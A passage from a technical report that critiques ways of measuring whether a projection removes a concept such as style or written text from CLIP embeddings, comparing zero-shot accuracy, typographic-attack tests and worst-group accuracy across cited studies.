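A cut-off at zero on the short coordinate is ten standard deviations from either group's mean, so it almost never misclassifies the style. Deleting the long coordinate removes 99.96% of the squared length but no information about style, while deleting the short one removes all of that information and barely changes the length.

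The retained fraction doesn't help here, since it would be 0.0004 after the useless deletion. Neither number measures the gap between the groups relative to the noise within them, which is what matters. Multiplying the short coordinate by 100 would multiply its contribution to the score by 10,000 without adding information. Probes, which are classifiers trained after the projection, can compensate for such differences in scale, so they give a different kind of evidence.

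The same problem affects the score when it is used to test retention. A subspace can keep 95% of the nouns' squared length but lose the one small coordinate that separates two kinds of dog.

Levi and Gilboa found that some coordinates of CLIP image and text embeddings have an average that is large compared with their spread. Such a coordinate makes every embedding longer but has almost the same value in all of them, so the added length carries little information. Working in the tangent space at μ should remove most of this shared part, provided that μ is the mean of the embeddings being scored.

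Other researchers measure separation against labels. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive-Augmented Flow Matching for Style-Content Disentanglement*, trained a network to split CLIP image embeddings into a content part and a style part. They clustered the results and measured how well the clusters matched the true labels, where 1 is a perfect match. Unmodified CLIP embeddings scored 0.37 for content and 0.58 for style, while the separated parts scored 0.96 and 0.95. Scaling every vector by the same factor wouldn't change these scores. The scores show that each part retains information about its own label, but the content part could still contain style information.

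### Words and images

Oldfield and colleagues computed the score only for words, but they used the noun subspace to classify photographs. Generalising from words to photographs is a large step in CLIP. *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* found that the average cosine between images and texts is close to zero, so image and text embeddings lie in separate cones. Even the cosines between pictures and their correct labels peak at only around 0.25 for the small photographs in *When Text and Images Don't Mix*.

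Running the same formula on images would not be enough to answer the question. If μ is the mean of the words, a typical image lies about 90° away from it, so the ceiling for images would be about 2.47 instead of the 0.98 estimated for captions. With an average cosine of 0.3 between images, about 0.74 of that 2.47 would come from an offset that all images share. An image score could therefore be high just because images are not texts. A fairer version would use the images' own mean and report retained fractions.

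It would also need labelled pictures, because images have no part of speech. For example, one could take photographs and paintings of the same objects and compare how much their embeddings vary with object and with style inside the noun subspace.

### What a zero score establishes

A score of exactly zero is a much stronger result than a small one. The score is an average of squares, so it is zero only if every term is zero, which means no scored word has any component in the subspace. Isolating the subspace then sends all of those words to the same point, μ, so no classifier can tell them apart. For those words, a zero score meets even the strictest of the four readings of "removed".

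Real word lists will hardly ever produce such a result, because some of their thousands of varied words will have a nonzero component in any given direction. After a deletion it occurs by construction. The complement projection sets the deleted coordinates to zero whether or not they had anything to do with the concept, so a zero score in the deleted subspace is no evidence about the directions outside it. Suppose that paintings sit at (1, 0.2) and photographs at (−1, −0.2), and that the subspace consists of the first coordinate. After deletion the score in that subspace is exactly zero, but the second coordinate still separates paintings from photographs.

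A small nonzero score limits how much the remainder of the concept can affect a classifier fixed before the projection, such as the one used in zero-shot classification. If the remainder in an image embedding has length 0.01, it can change the dot product with any class-name embedding of length one by at most 0.01, which is too little to change the label unless two class names are nearly tied. The same remainder can still be easy to detect for a classifier trained on the projected embeddings.

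## Zero-shot accuracy on the classes that should survive

Oldfield and colleagues measured zero-shot accuracy on images, the share that CLIP still labels correctly after the noun projection. This tests retention, but they also treated it as indirect evidence of removal because they expected accuracy to rise, not just hold steady.

### The test and the reasoning behind it

Let z be the embedding of an image and t_c the embedding of the name of class c. Oldfield and colleagues isolated the noun part of z with their spherical projection and compared the result, Π(z), with the unchanged class-name embeddings:

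predicted label = the class c with the largest cos(Π(z), t_c).

Only the image vectors change. The class-name vectors keep their lengths, so the loss of accuracy that Sharma and Saxena saw after rescaling every vector does not arise. Nothing is fitted to the images, so the test could use each dataset's training images without any risk of memorisation.

We might expect the projection to raise accuracy because a picture's style should not matter for naming the object in it. The colour of a digit, for example, has no bearing on which digit it is. If the noun subspace holds the object and leaves out the style, projecting onto it removes a distraction.

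This argument relies on two claims. The first is that removing style raises accuracy, which is true only if style was causing errors. The second is that a rise in accuracy means style has been removed, which doesn't follow from the first because accuracy can rise for other reasons.

### Fifteen datasets and three models

The table gives the percentage of correct labels before and after the noun projection.

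| Dataset | ViT-B/32 | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 56.5 → 57.8 | 61.6 → 62.8 | 69.0 → 70.1 |
| MIT-States | 45.3 → 45.5 | 47.8 → 48.3 | 51.8 → 52.5 |
| UT Zappos | 82.2 → 87.7 | 89.1 → 88.1 | 90.4 → 90.1 |
| DomainNet | 50.6 → 50.8 | 54.4 → 54.7 | 59.6 → 60.0 |
| StanfordCars | 58.5 → 58.6 | 62.5 → 62.7 | 74.7 → 76.0 |
| Caltech101 | 80.0 → 81.9 | 82.0 → 82.9 | 80.9 → 82.8 |
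| Food101 | 75.2 → 76.3 | 81.5 → 82.1 | 87.4 → 87.7 |
| CIFAR10 | 87.5 → 87.9 | 88.8 → 89.1 | 91.7 → 90.6 |
| CIFAR100 | 60.4 → 61.4 | 62.4 → 63.9 | 72.7 → 73.9 |
| OxfordPets | 73.8 → 75.2 | 76.1 → 77.0 | 82.5 → 83.1 |
| Flowers102 | 62.5 → 61.0 | 65.2 → 65.4 | 74.6 → 74.7 |
| Caltech256 | 80.1 → 81.5 | 81.7 → 83.4 | 86.8 → 88.1 |
| STL10 | 96.1 → 96.3 | 96.9 → 97.0 | 97.7 → 96.9 |
| MNIST | 29.1 → 29.8 | 48.0 → 55.0 | 59.7 → 58.9 |
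| FER2013 | 37.8 → 44.7 | 41.9 → 48.6 | 35.7 → 46.4 |
| **Datasets that improved** | 14 | 14 | 11 |

On ViT-B/32 only Flowers102 got worse, and on ViT-B/16 only UT Zappos, a collection of shoe photographs. ViT-L/14 lost accuracy on four datasets.

Counting wins overstates the effect, because a gain of 0.1 points on StanfordCars counts as much as a gain of 6.9 on FER2013. The median gain was 1.0 point on ViT-B/32 and 0.6 on each of the other two models. Four collections of everyday objects (ImageNet, Caltech101, Caltech256 and CIFAR100) gained between 0.9 and 1.9 points on every model, so there is probably a real effect of about one point, roughly what Radford and colleagues gained by putting the class name in a short phrase.

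Most of the larger gains did not carry over between models. Accuracy on UT Zappos rose 5.5 points on ViT-B/32 but fell slightly on the other models. Accuracy on MNIST (handwritten digits) rose 7.0 points on ViT-B/16 but fell 0.8 points on ViT-L/14.

DomainNet mixes photographs, paintings, clip art and sketches of the same objects, so a benefit from removing style should show up there. Accuracy on it rose by 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 points, less than the rise on ImageNet for any model. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the projection helps by removing style.

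### Which directions the projection drops

All of these results use k = 500, which drops 12 of the 512 directions in the two smaller models but 268 of the 768 in ViT-L/14.

The choice of the 12 directions matters as much as their number. At λ = 0.5, they are the directions along which adjectives, verbs and adverbs together exceed nouns by the most. Because the three penalties add up, the 12 could include directions that are very important for every kind of word, including nouns.

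The two baselines, PCA of the words and its spherical version, do the opposite and drop the directions along which the words vary least. On ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16, ordinary PCA never changed accuracy by more than 0.4 points. Such a small change is expected from a projection that removes the 12 least used directions out of 512.

The ViT-L/14 result is more surprising because PCA discarded 268 of the 768 directions, yet all 15 accuracies matched the baseline to the last reported digit.

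Accuracy can evidently stay the same whether the projection deletes almost nothing or a third of the embedding space. We also can't tell from it how much information about style was in the 268 discarded directions or is in the 500 that remain. To see why, we need to work out what decides the label.

### The few directions that decide a label

Take a flat projection with matrix P and class names of length one. The cosine similarity between the projected image and class c is (Pz)·t_c / ‖Pz‖. The length ‖Pz‖ is the same for every class, so it can't affect the ranking. The matrix P is symmetric, which gives

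(Pz)·t_c = z·(Pt_c).

Class a therefore scores higher than class b exactly when z·P(t_a − t_b) is positive. With C classes, all of these comparisons follow from the dot products of z with the C − 1 differences P(t_c − t_1), one for each class other than the first. Adding a vector orthogonal to all of these differences to z doesn't change any predicted label.

Zeng (2026), in *DEFTS*, proves most of this for unmodified CLIP, showing that the label depends only on the part of the image embedding within the span of the C class-name embeddings. The step from C to C − 1 is a standard observation about linear classifiers. *Exact Natarajan Dimension of Homogeneous Multiclass Linear Predictors* (2026) notes that adding the same vector to every class's weights preserves all score differences and ties, so one can subtract the first class's weights from all of them, leaving C − 1 vectors to work with.

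| Dataset | Classes | Directions that can affect a label, at most | Share of 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FER2013 | 7 | 6 | 1.2% |
| CIFAR10 | 10 | 9 | 1.8% |
| OxfordPets | 37 | 36 | 7.0% |
| Food101 | 101 | 100 | 19.5% |
| StanfordCars | 196 | 195 | 38.1% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 512 | 100% |

On CIFAR10, then, the test gives no information about at least 503 of the 512 directions. ImageNet has enough classes to cover the whole space, but the embeddings of its class names differ much more along some directions than others, and directions along which they barely differ have hardly any influence on the classification. For any one image, the choice between the two leading classes still depends on a single direction.

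The identity above also explains the ViT-L/14 result. Class names are words or short phrases, and PCA picked the 500 directions that best capture words. If the names lie almost entirely within those directions, then Pt_c is nearly the same as t_c and the scores barely change, regardless of the image embeddings' components in the other 268 directions.

Projecting the image embeddings gives exactly the same labels as projecting the class-name embeddings instead, provided one does not rescale the names afterwards. A rise in accuracy is therefore as much a result of better class vectors as of cleaner images. The class vectors have plenty of room to improve, because the embedding of a class name is not at the centre of the embeddings of its images. Zeng replaced the names with the average embeddings of labelled images from each class, projected onto the span of the names, and accuracy rose well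 above the zero-shot level.

The spherical projection that Oldfield and colleagues used for the main results behaves slightly differently. Let u be the projected tangent vector. The dot product of the final embedding with a class name is

Exp(u)·t_c = cos(‖u‖) (μ·t_c) + (sin(‖u‖)/‖u‖) (u·t_c).

Both multipliers are the same for all classes, so the ranking depends on u through C − 1 differences, as before, and also through its length ‖u‖, which sets the balance between the two terms. The first term measures only how close each class name is to the mean μ, regardless of the image's content. Its weight relative to the second is ‖u‖/tan(‖u‖), which is 0.64 for a vector of length 1 and 0.71 if the projection shortens that vector to 0.9. Shortening therefore favors the class names nearest the mean, whichever object or style the picture shows. This could raise or lower accuracy on a given dataset,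 and neither change would be evidence about style.

### Facial expressions in a noun subspace

FER2013 contains small photographs of faces, each labelled with one of seven expressions, such as happy or angry. It had the largest accuracy gain of any dataset on ViT-B/32 and ViT-L/14, and the second largest on ViT-B/16. A projection that kept objects and removed appearance should have lowered accuracy towards the 14% expected from random guessing, because every picture shows the same kind of object and only its appearance varies.

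The spherical baseline keeps as many directions but has no penalty on the other word classes, and it changed accuracy on FER2013 by only 0.2, 0.8 and 0.1 points on the three models. The gain must therefore come from discarding the directions that the penalty removed, in which adjectives, verbs and adverbs outweigh nouns. So we can't defend the noun-only reading by pointing out that the noun list includes "happiness" and "sadness", even though CLIP probably embeds them near "happy" and "sad". Discarding directions that favour adjectives made CLIP better at recognising emotions, which we normally describe with adjectives.

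The projection more likely corrected a bias between the labels. Photographs of faces have a lot in common, and if what they share makes their embeddings more similar to that of one expression's name, CLIP will choose that label too often. A projection that removes this bias will raise accuracy without separating objects from appearance. The baseline accuracies are consistent with this explanation. ViT-L/14 is the strongest of the three models on most of the other datasets but the weakest on FER2013, at 35.7%, which suggests that the class names match the images poorly, not that the embedding lacks information. Counting how often CLIP gives each label before and after the projection would test this explanation without new data.

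### Cats and dogs, photographs and sketches

Two small examples show that accuracy and style are only loosely connected. The first reuses the toy embedding from the start of the report, whose three entries are the object, the style and the shared part, but replaces the paintings with sketches. The class names "cat" and "dog" again have embeddings (2, 0, 2) and (−2, 0, 2). Their difference is (4, 0, 0), so the sign of an image's first entry decides its label.

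| Operation | Sketched cat | Photographed dog | Can a classifier tell sketches from photographs? | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 1, 2) | (−2, −1, 2) | Yes, perfectly | 100% |
| Delete the second entry | (2, 0, 2) | (−2, 0, 2) | No | 100% |
| Delete the third entry | (2, 1, 0) | (−2, −1, 0) | Yes, perfectly | 100% |

Accuracy is the same after both deletions, even though one removes the style completely and the other leaves it fully intact. This would also be true if accuracy were imperfect. For example, if noise in the first entry caused errors in one image out of ten, accuracy would be 90% in all three rows.

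In the second example, accuracy rises for the reason Oldfield and colleagues had in mind, but the style remains afterwards. Suppose the object entry is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and style now occupies both other entries, which are 1 for sketches and −1 for photographs. Let the class names be (1, 2, 2) for "cat" and (−1, −2, 2) for "dog". Their difference is (2, 4, 0), so the name "cat" leans strongly towards sketches in the second entry.

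| Image | Embedding | "Cat" score minus "dog" score | Label | Difference after deleting the second entry | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographed cat | (1, −1, −1) | −2 | Dog (wrong) | 2 | Cat |
| Sketched cat | (1, 1, 1) | 6 | Cat | 2 | Cat |
| Photographed dog | (−1, −1, −1) | −6 | Dog | −2 | Dog |
| Sketched dog | (−1, 1, 1) | 2 | Cat (wrong) | −2 | Dog |

Accuracy rises from 50% to 100%, but the third entry still separates sketches from photographs without error. The projection removed the influence of style on these two class names but left style in the embedding.

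Real CLIP embeddings are probably closer to the first example. Uselis and colleagues found that the directions for different concepts were nearly at right angles, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.53 to 0.55 for directions belonging to the same concept. If style is almost at right angles to the differences between object names, it has little influence on zero-shot labels, so removing it can't improve accuracy by much, though a gain of a point or so is still possible.

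There is also direct evidence that an image's similarity to a class name is unaffected by much of what the image embedding contains. In *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP*, Herzog and Wang (2026) ranked pictures from an easy collection of cats and dogs by their similarity to a class name, and separately by their similarity to another picture. They scored each ranking by mean average precision, which is 100 if all the pictures with the right label come first. With CLIP ViT-B/16, ranking by class name scored 99.3 and ranking by picture scored 87.1. A comparison between two pictures uses the whole embedding, so a cat and a dog on similar sofas can be rated similar. DINOv2, which was trained on images without text, had the same difficulty and scored 81.8.

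### What lies in the ignored directions

*Is Complex Training Necessary for Long-Tailed OOD Detection?* (2026) describes the same limit in image classifiers that should notice when an input is unlike anything in their training data. A detector that uses only the classifier's outputs can't respond to variation at right angles to the class vectors. In the classifiers the paper examines, rare classes often varied more in those directions than common classes did.

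An experiment in *Project-Probe-Aggregate* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2025) suggests that a concept targeted for removal can also lie outside the directions of the class names. The researchers used Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds, in which about 95% of the waterbirds used for training appear on water. They deleted the directions of the two class names from CLIP's image embeddings and trained a new classifier on the remainder. If the remainder held information about the background, the classifier should rely on it and misclassify birds on unusual backgrounds.

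The classifier's mistakes included 80.4% of the training images from the group on which an ordinary classifier does worst, compared with 46.4% for a rival method that looks at the mistakes of zero-shot CLIP. Only 44.3% of the images that Zhu and colleagues flagged belonged to that group, so background was not the only cause of error. Still, the part of the embedding that zero-shot accuracy ignores contained a good deal of information about the background.

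Zeng tested classifiers that assign each image to the class with the nearest average embedding, once using the full embedding and once using only its projection onto the span of the class names. The projected version did better on several of 12 datasets, including Food101. So the directions that zero-shot classification uses hold most of the class information that a simple classifier needs. Zero-shot accuracy is therefore a reasonable check on whether class information was retained, but a poor check on whether style was removed, because there's no similar reason to expect those directions to hold most of the style.

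Even as a retention test, zero-shot accuracy tends to understate how much class information survives. In Zeng's experiments with ViT-L/14, it averaged 74.65% over the 12 datasets, while a linear classifier trained on 16 labelled images per class reached 85.12%, so the embeddings contain class information that matching against class names misses. If accuracy drops after a projection, as it did on Flowers102 with ViT-B/32, the information may be gone, or it may remain in a form that no longer matches the names. Determining which happened would require training a classifier on the projected embeddings.

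### Projecting onto the axes of class names

In a useful companion experiment, Herzog and Wang measured both what a projection helped and what it harmed. They embedded the phrase "a photo of a" followed by each ImageNet class name and kept the directions along which these embeddings vary most, half as many as the embedding has dimensions. They projected images from every dataset onto the subspace spanned by these directions, so most of the test classes were not used to choose it.

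The task was image retrieval, in which the model ranks pictures by their similarity to a given one, and the ranking is good if pictures with the same label come first. The projection raised mean average precision on all 13 datasets for both sizes of CLIP tested, from an average of 41.6 to 49.0 for ViT-B/32 and from 53.7 to 61.3 for ViT-L/14. The largest gains were on pet breeds, where ViT-B/32 went from 31.2 to 47.7.

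They then applied the same subspace to BDD100K, where they expected it to fail. BDD100K is a collection of street scenes filmed from cars, with labels for the weather and the time of day. The projection lowered ViT-L/14's mean average precision by 2.3 points for weather and 1.0 point for time of day. Captions that a language model wrote from the projected embeddings still mentioned the main objects in the scenes but not that it was night.

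This supports part of the reasoning behind the zero-shot test. A subspace learned from the names of things can improve object recognition while losing information about the conditions in which the photos were taken. Herzog and Wang conclude that the projection helps only when a dataset's labels match the main subject of its images.

Although the projection discarded half of all directions, retrieval by weather and time of day got only slightly worse. Points of average precision on different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but a loss of one or two next to an average gain of 7.6 suggests that most of the information about weather and daylight survived. Someone who saw only the gains on objects might well have concluded that the projection had removed it.

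The gains also depend on the kind of classifier. Herzog and Wang tested CLIP ViT-B/16 with 16 labelled images per class and no class names. When they labelled each image by the nearest class average, the projection raised accuracy from 73.5% to 77.5%. Linear discriminant analysis, which learns from the data how much weight to give each direction, scored 79.5% without the projection and 79.6% with it. This suggests that the projection helped the nearest-average method by turning down directions that the method had weighted too heavily.

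### What an average hides within a class

The zero-shot test also represents each class by one vector and reports one average, which is a problem when the members of a class look very different. Moayeri, Rabbat and colleagues (2024), in *Embracing Diversity*, found that CLIP recognised 97.3% of typical pears but only 45.2% of peeled ones and 30.3% of puréed ones. It recognised 84.5% of typical foxes but only 52.0% of Arctic foxes, which can look more like a typical wolf. In a task with both apes and monkeys as classes, CLIP correctly classified 14% of gibbons, which are apes but resemble monkeys, and 93.5% of other apes.

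These gaps are larger than any of the changes that the noun projection made. In two tasks built from MIT-States, a collection of images of objects in different states such as sliced or peeled, ViT-B/16 averaged 66.7% accuracy overall and 40.7% on the worst state of each object. Accuracy on DollarStreet, which has photographs of household objects from homes around the world, was 51.5% overall and 34.8% for the income group with the lowest accuracy. The gap can be between values of the concept itself, as on Waterbirds, where ViT-L/14 scores 88.2% overall and 26.5% on its worst combination of bird and background.

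A projection could widen such a gap even as average accuracy rises. Suppose 95% of a dataset's images are typical and 5% are not, and the projection raises accuracy on the typical images from 90% to 92% but lowers it on the others from 50% to 30%. Overall accuracy would still rise from 88.0% to 88.9%, a gain much like those in the table of 15 datasets.

This is a particular worry when the concept is appearance. A puréed pear differs from an ordinary one in how it looks, and the words for the difference are mostly adjectives. Moayeri and colleagues found that adding such words to the class name usually made CLIP better at picking out unusual members of the class. Adding "molten" to "cake" improved its average precision on those images by more than 40 points. Removing information about appearance might bring a puréed pear closer to the typical pear, as the reasoning behind the zero-shot test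 assumes, or it might delete the only features by which CLIP could recognise it.

Overall accuracy can also understate gains on the hardest subgroups. Moayeri and colleagues replaced the single class vector with many descriptions per class and scored each image by its 16 closest matches. On DollarStreet, overall accuracy rose by only 1.2 points, but accuracy on the worst fifth of subgroups rose from 11.0% to 15.1%. When they used fewer matches, accuracy on the hardest classes kept improving after overall accuracy started to fall. Oldfield and colleagues report only overall accuracy for each dataset, so we can't tell whether the gains of about one point on everyday objects came from typical pictures, unusual ones or both.

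## Zero-shot tests of the concept itself

Accuracy on object names can rise or hold steady whether or not a projection removed the concept. A more direct test is to have CLIP classify the concept itself, using the labels "a painting" and "a photograph" if the concept is style. Accuracy well above chance shows that some style information survived. Researchers often treat accuracy near chance as a sign of removal.

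Chance here means the accuracy of the best constant guess, which is 90% if 90% of the test images are photographs. A comparison with the unmodified model is also necessary, because if CLIP couldn't classify images by the concept before the projection, its failure afterwards is no evidence of removal.

A second test uses conflict images, in which the concept and the true class point to different labels. One example is the apple with "iPad" written on a piece of paper, known as a typographic attack. CLIP can label such a picture with the object, the written word or something else. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) use "object accuracy" for the share of pictures labelled with the object and "attack accuracy" for the share labelled with the word. Low object accuracy can mean either that the word still decides the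 label or that the edit has damaged the object information. Attack accuracy distinguishes the two cases because it is high only when the word still decides the label.

Both numbers still measure only whether the image is more similar to the concept than to the object. Suppose the apple picture has a similarity of 0.25 with "apple", 0.27 with "iPad" and about 0.18 with 98 other names. An edit that lowers the similarity with "iPad" to 0.24 corrects the label. But "iPad" still ranks second of 100 names, so anyone who looks at the ranking can tell what the note says.

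### A projection trained to ignore written words

Materzyńska and colleagues trained their projection on examples with five parts: a photograph, its class name, a string of letters as text, a picture of that string on a white background, and the photograph with the string drawn over it. Half the strings were English words and half were random letters. Training adjusted a 512 × 256 matrix to give both versions of the photograph and the class name similar embeddings after projection, and to separate pairs that could be matched only by reading the string. A penalty kept the matrix close to orthogonal, so it approximates a projection onto a 256-dimensional subspace of the 512-dimensional embedding space.

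They then compared the projection with unmodified CLIP on tasks where performance should drop and tasks where it should not. The reading tasks used 20,258 English words held out of the training set and an equal number of nonsense strings.

| Task | Desired change | CLIP | Projection | Same, without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Match a picture of a word to the word as text | Fall | 76.27% | 1.39% | 0.01% |
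| Match a picture of a nonsense string to the string as text | Fall | 61.88% | 0.09% | 0.01% |
| Match a photograph with a word on it to the word as text | Fall | 62.57% | 0.18% | 0.01% |
| Match a photograph with a word on it to a picture of the word | Fall | 98.87% | 9.14% | 0.09% |
| Match a photograph with a word on it to the plain photograph | Rise | 89.97% | 97.84% | 23.48% |
| Name the object in a photograph with a word on it | Rise | 33.04% | 40.62% | 9.40% |
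| Name the object in a plain photograph | Hold | 56.72% | 50.37% | 12.89% |

The whole table is much more informative than any single row. On the reading tasks alone, the version without the penalty is the better of the two because it reads practically nothing, but the other rows show that this is because it has lost most of its ability to recognise objects too. Judged only on naming objects in plain photographs, unmodified CLIP would be the best choice.

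Combining two rows into one number can also mislead. The written words lowered unmodified CLIP's accuracy on objects by 23.7 points, but with the projection they lowered it by only 9.8. About 7.6 points of that difference come from better accuracy on the photographs with written words, and the other 6.4 come from worse accuracy on the plain ones.

The reading scores are also well above chance. A random guess among 20,258 words is right 0.005% of the time, so the 1.39% for real words is about 280 times chance and the 0.09% for nonsense strings is about 18 times chance. The projection may remove less information about real words because CLIP connects a written word with pictures of what it names. Materzyńska and colleagues found that unmodified CLIP matched ImageNet photographs to pictures of the written class name 10.58% of the time, against 0.1% by chance. A projection that keeps information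 about objects might therefore keep some of a word's meaning.

Adding more penalties on reading did not solve the problem either. The final version penalised only one of three kinds of matching by reading. When Materzyńska and colleagues penalised all three, the match between pictures of words and text fell from 1.39% to 0.07%, but the match between marked photographs and pictures of words rose slightly, from 9.14% to 10.45%. Someone who tracked only the first measure would have concluded that the extra penalties worked.

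The most realistic test used 180 photographs of 20 objects with misleading words attached. Accuracy in identifying the objects rose from 49.4% (89 photographs) to 77.2% (139). This is good evidence that the effect carries over to real scenes, because training used only computer-drawn words. But the photographs repeat the same 20 objects, so they provide weaker evidence than 180 independent photographs would.

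Materzyńska and colleagues also counted the words that appeared in images generated with the projection, which is a separate kind of test.

### Switching off the parts that read

More recent defences change the image encoder instead of projecting its output. The encoder divides a picture into patches, and units called attention heads gather information from the patches into a summary that becomes the embedding. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) ranked the heads by how much of their attention went to patches containing text. They then switched off heads in that order, skipping any that didn't help against attacks, as long as accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by less than one point. They switched off 8 of the 144 heads in the smallest model and no more than 29 in any model.

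They measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes, with and without a wrong class name drawn on the picture. They also tested reading directly, by showing each model a photograph of a word and having it choose the right word from a short list. As a comparison, they left the model unchanged and blurred any text that a detector found in the picture.

| Model | Plain pictures | Wrong name drawn on | Same, heads off | Same, text blurred | Reading, before → after |
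|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 74.4 | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 → 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 79.8 | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 → 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 83.7 | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 → 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 83.2 | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 → 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 85.1 | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 → 54.5 |

The gain on conflict images poorly predicts how much reading ability is lost. ViT-H gained 21.3 points on these images and lost 12.2 points in reading, while ViT-B gained 19.9 points and lost 30.5. The three largest models still chose the right word more than half of the time. Hufe and colleagues present the method as a defence and warn against using it where reading matters, so the remaining reading ability would be a failure only if the aim were to remove written words from the embedding.

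Accuracy on the blurred pictures is a useful reference for what to expect once the text is gone. It is higher than the edited models' accuracy at every size but lower than accuracy on plain pictures, probably because the text and the blur hide part of the object. We therefore shouldn't expect even a perfect edit to reach the plain-picture accuracy.

Liu and colleagues looked for reading heads without using class labels. They decomposed each head's output into recurring patterns, picked the heads whose patterns responded to text, and turned those heads' attention away from the patches. Averaged over five models, one version of the method raised object accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs from 45.6% to 75.8%, with a corresponding fall in attack accuracy. Accuracy on plain pictures fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. A variant that suppresses a head only when its output is unusually strong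 improved object accuracy less, but also reduced accuracy on plain pictures less.

They acknowledge that they did not test how well the edited models can still read, so their results concern the influence of written words on object labels. They also list attacks they did not test, such as handwriting, extreme warping and very faint text.

Unlike most such studies, this one included a comparison with random edits. For each model, 20 random sets of late-layer heads, each as large as the chosen set, were suppressed. The average change in object accuracy on marked pictures ranged from −5.1 to +7.9 points across models. The best random set for each model raised accuracy by 11.7 to 16.5 points, perhaps because it included some reading heads. Suppressing the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. A gain of about 12 points on such pictures is therefore weak evidence that an edit affected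 what it was meant to.

Another defence in the same comparison, Defense-Prefix by Azuma and Matsui, adds a learned token to the captions and leaves the image encoder unchanged, so the image embeddings contain as much information about the written word as before. Accuracy on Materzyńska and colleagues' photographs still rose from 45.6% to 67.8%, which shows that a gain on conflict images can come entirely from the text side. Liu and colleagues measured a lower accuracy, 63.7%, for Dyslexify.

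### Worst-group accuracy

In many datasets the concept usually agrees with the class, and the conflict images are the exceptions. In Waterbirds, they are the waterbirds on land and the landbirds on water. Researchers divide the test images into groups, one for each combination of a concept value a and a class y, and report

worst-group accuracy = the minimum, over all pairs (a, y), of the accuracy on images with concept a and class y.

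*PRISM* (Molahasani, Motamedi and colleagues, 2025) reports that a CLIP model has accuracies of 99.0%, 87.6%, 59.8% and 38.3% on the four Waterbirds groups, and an overall accuracy of 92.8%.

Worst-group accuracy can rise even when a projection destroys useful information. With two classes, random guessing is right about half the time in every group. Deleting the entire embedding and guessing would therefore raise this model's worst-group accuracy from 38.3% to about 50% and close the gap between average and worst-group accuracy. Only the fall in average accuracy, from 92.8% to about 50%, would reveal the damage. A gain in worst-group accuracy counts as a success only if average accuracy stays high and worst-group accuracy ends well above 50%.

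Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, removed unwanted concepts from ViT-B/32 embeddings. They found 50 directions that describe the images of a dataset well and rotated them so that each image relied on only a few. To identify the directions for backgrounds, they compared each direction with captions that paired a bird type with a background, and looked for those whose best-matching captions shared a background but named different birds. They then rebuilt the image embeddings without those directions.

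They did the same with two other datasets. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities' faces, and the task was to tell blond hair from other hair when the unwanted concept was eyeglasses. iWildCam contains photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, with 182 classes of animal, and the unwanted concept was the camera's location.

| Image embedding | Waterbirds, average / worst group | CelebA, average / worst group | iWildCam, accuracy | iWildCam, macro-recall |
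|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 84.8 / 38.1 | 81.2 / 74.2 | 6.23 | 0.002 |
| Rebuilt from all 50 directions | 85.5 / 39.0 | 78.1 / 74.9 | 3.83 | 0.001 |
| Rebuilt without the unwanted directions | 89.6 / 60.7 | 82.6 / 75.1 | 18.8 | 0.006 |

The Waterbirds result is convincing evidence that the background lost influence over the label. The worst group gained 22.6 points and the average also rose, while rebuilding the embeddings without removing anything gained only 0.9 points. On CelebA the worst group gained 0.9 points, and rebuilding alone produced nearly all of that gain. Rebuilding alone also gave the smallest gap between the average and the worst group, 3.2 points, but only because the average dropped.

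Accuracy on iWildCam tripled, but the gain could come largely from choosing one or a few common classes more often, without recognizing animals any better. Macro-recall is the share of each class's images that the model labels correctly, averaged over the classes. The edited embeddings scored 0.006, only slightly above the 1/182, or about 0.0055, that a model would score by giving every image the same label.

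### Deleting concepts by name

Molahasani and colleagues used no images to find the unwanted concept. They gave a language model the class names and had it list properties that often go with them, such as land and water for birds. In the simpler of their two methods, PRISM-mini, CLIP embeds these phrases, the embeddings form the columns of a matrix A, and the projection is

P = I − A(AᵀA)⁻¹Aᵀ.

This is the complement projection for the subspace that the phrases span. The full method, PRISM, instead has the language model write scene descriptions for every combination of class and property. PRISM then learns a linear map that brings together descriptions of the same class in different settings and keeps apart descriptions of different classes in the same setting. The table gives results for ViT-L/14. Orth-Proj is an older method that deletes the directions of fixed phrases from the text embeddings.

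| Method | Waterbirds, average / worst group | CelebA, average / worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3 / 36.4 | 87.6 / 72.8 |
| Orth-Proj | 86.4 / 45.3 | 87.0 / 71.1 |
| PRISM-mini | 92.6 / 69.5 | 84.4 / 82.6 |
| PRISM | 93.6 / 84.2 | 86.9 / 84.0 |

PRISM raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 47.8 points, and average accuracy rose too. But its results depend heavily on the words the language model generates. When Molahasani and colleagues ran PRISM on CelebA with five language models, worst-group accuracy ranged from 58.9%, well below unmodified CLIP, to 84.0%. PRISM's CelebA figures aren't comparable with Zhao and colleagues', because the models differ and the worst group depends on which attribute defines the groups.

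None of these gains requires any change to the image embeddings. As with the flat noun projection, editing the class names alone would give the same labels. PRISM applies its map P to both the image embedding z and each class-name embedding t, and

(Pz)·(Pt) = z·(PᵀPt),

so replacing each class vector t with PᵀPt has the same effect. One can thus get the whole improvement on Waterbirds by editing two class vectors and leaving the background in every image embedding. Worst-group accuracy is a good measure of whether a classifier relies on the background, but a poor one of whether the embedding still contains it.

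### Information that no caption matches

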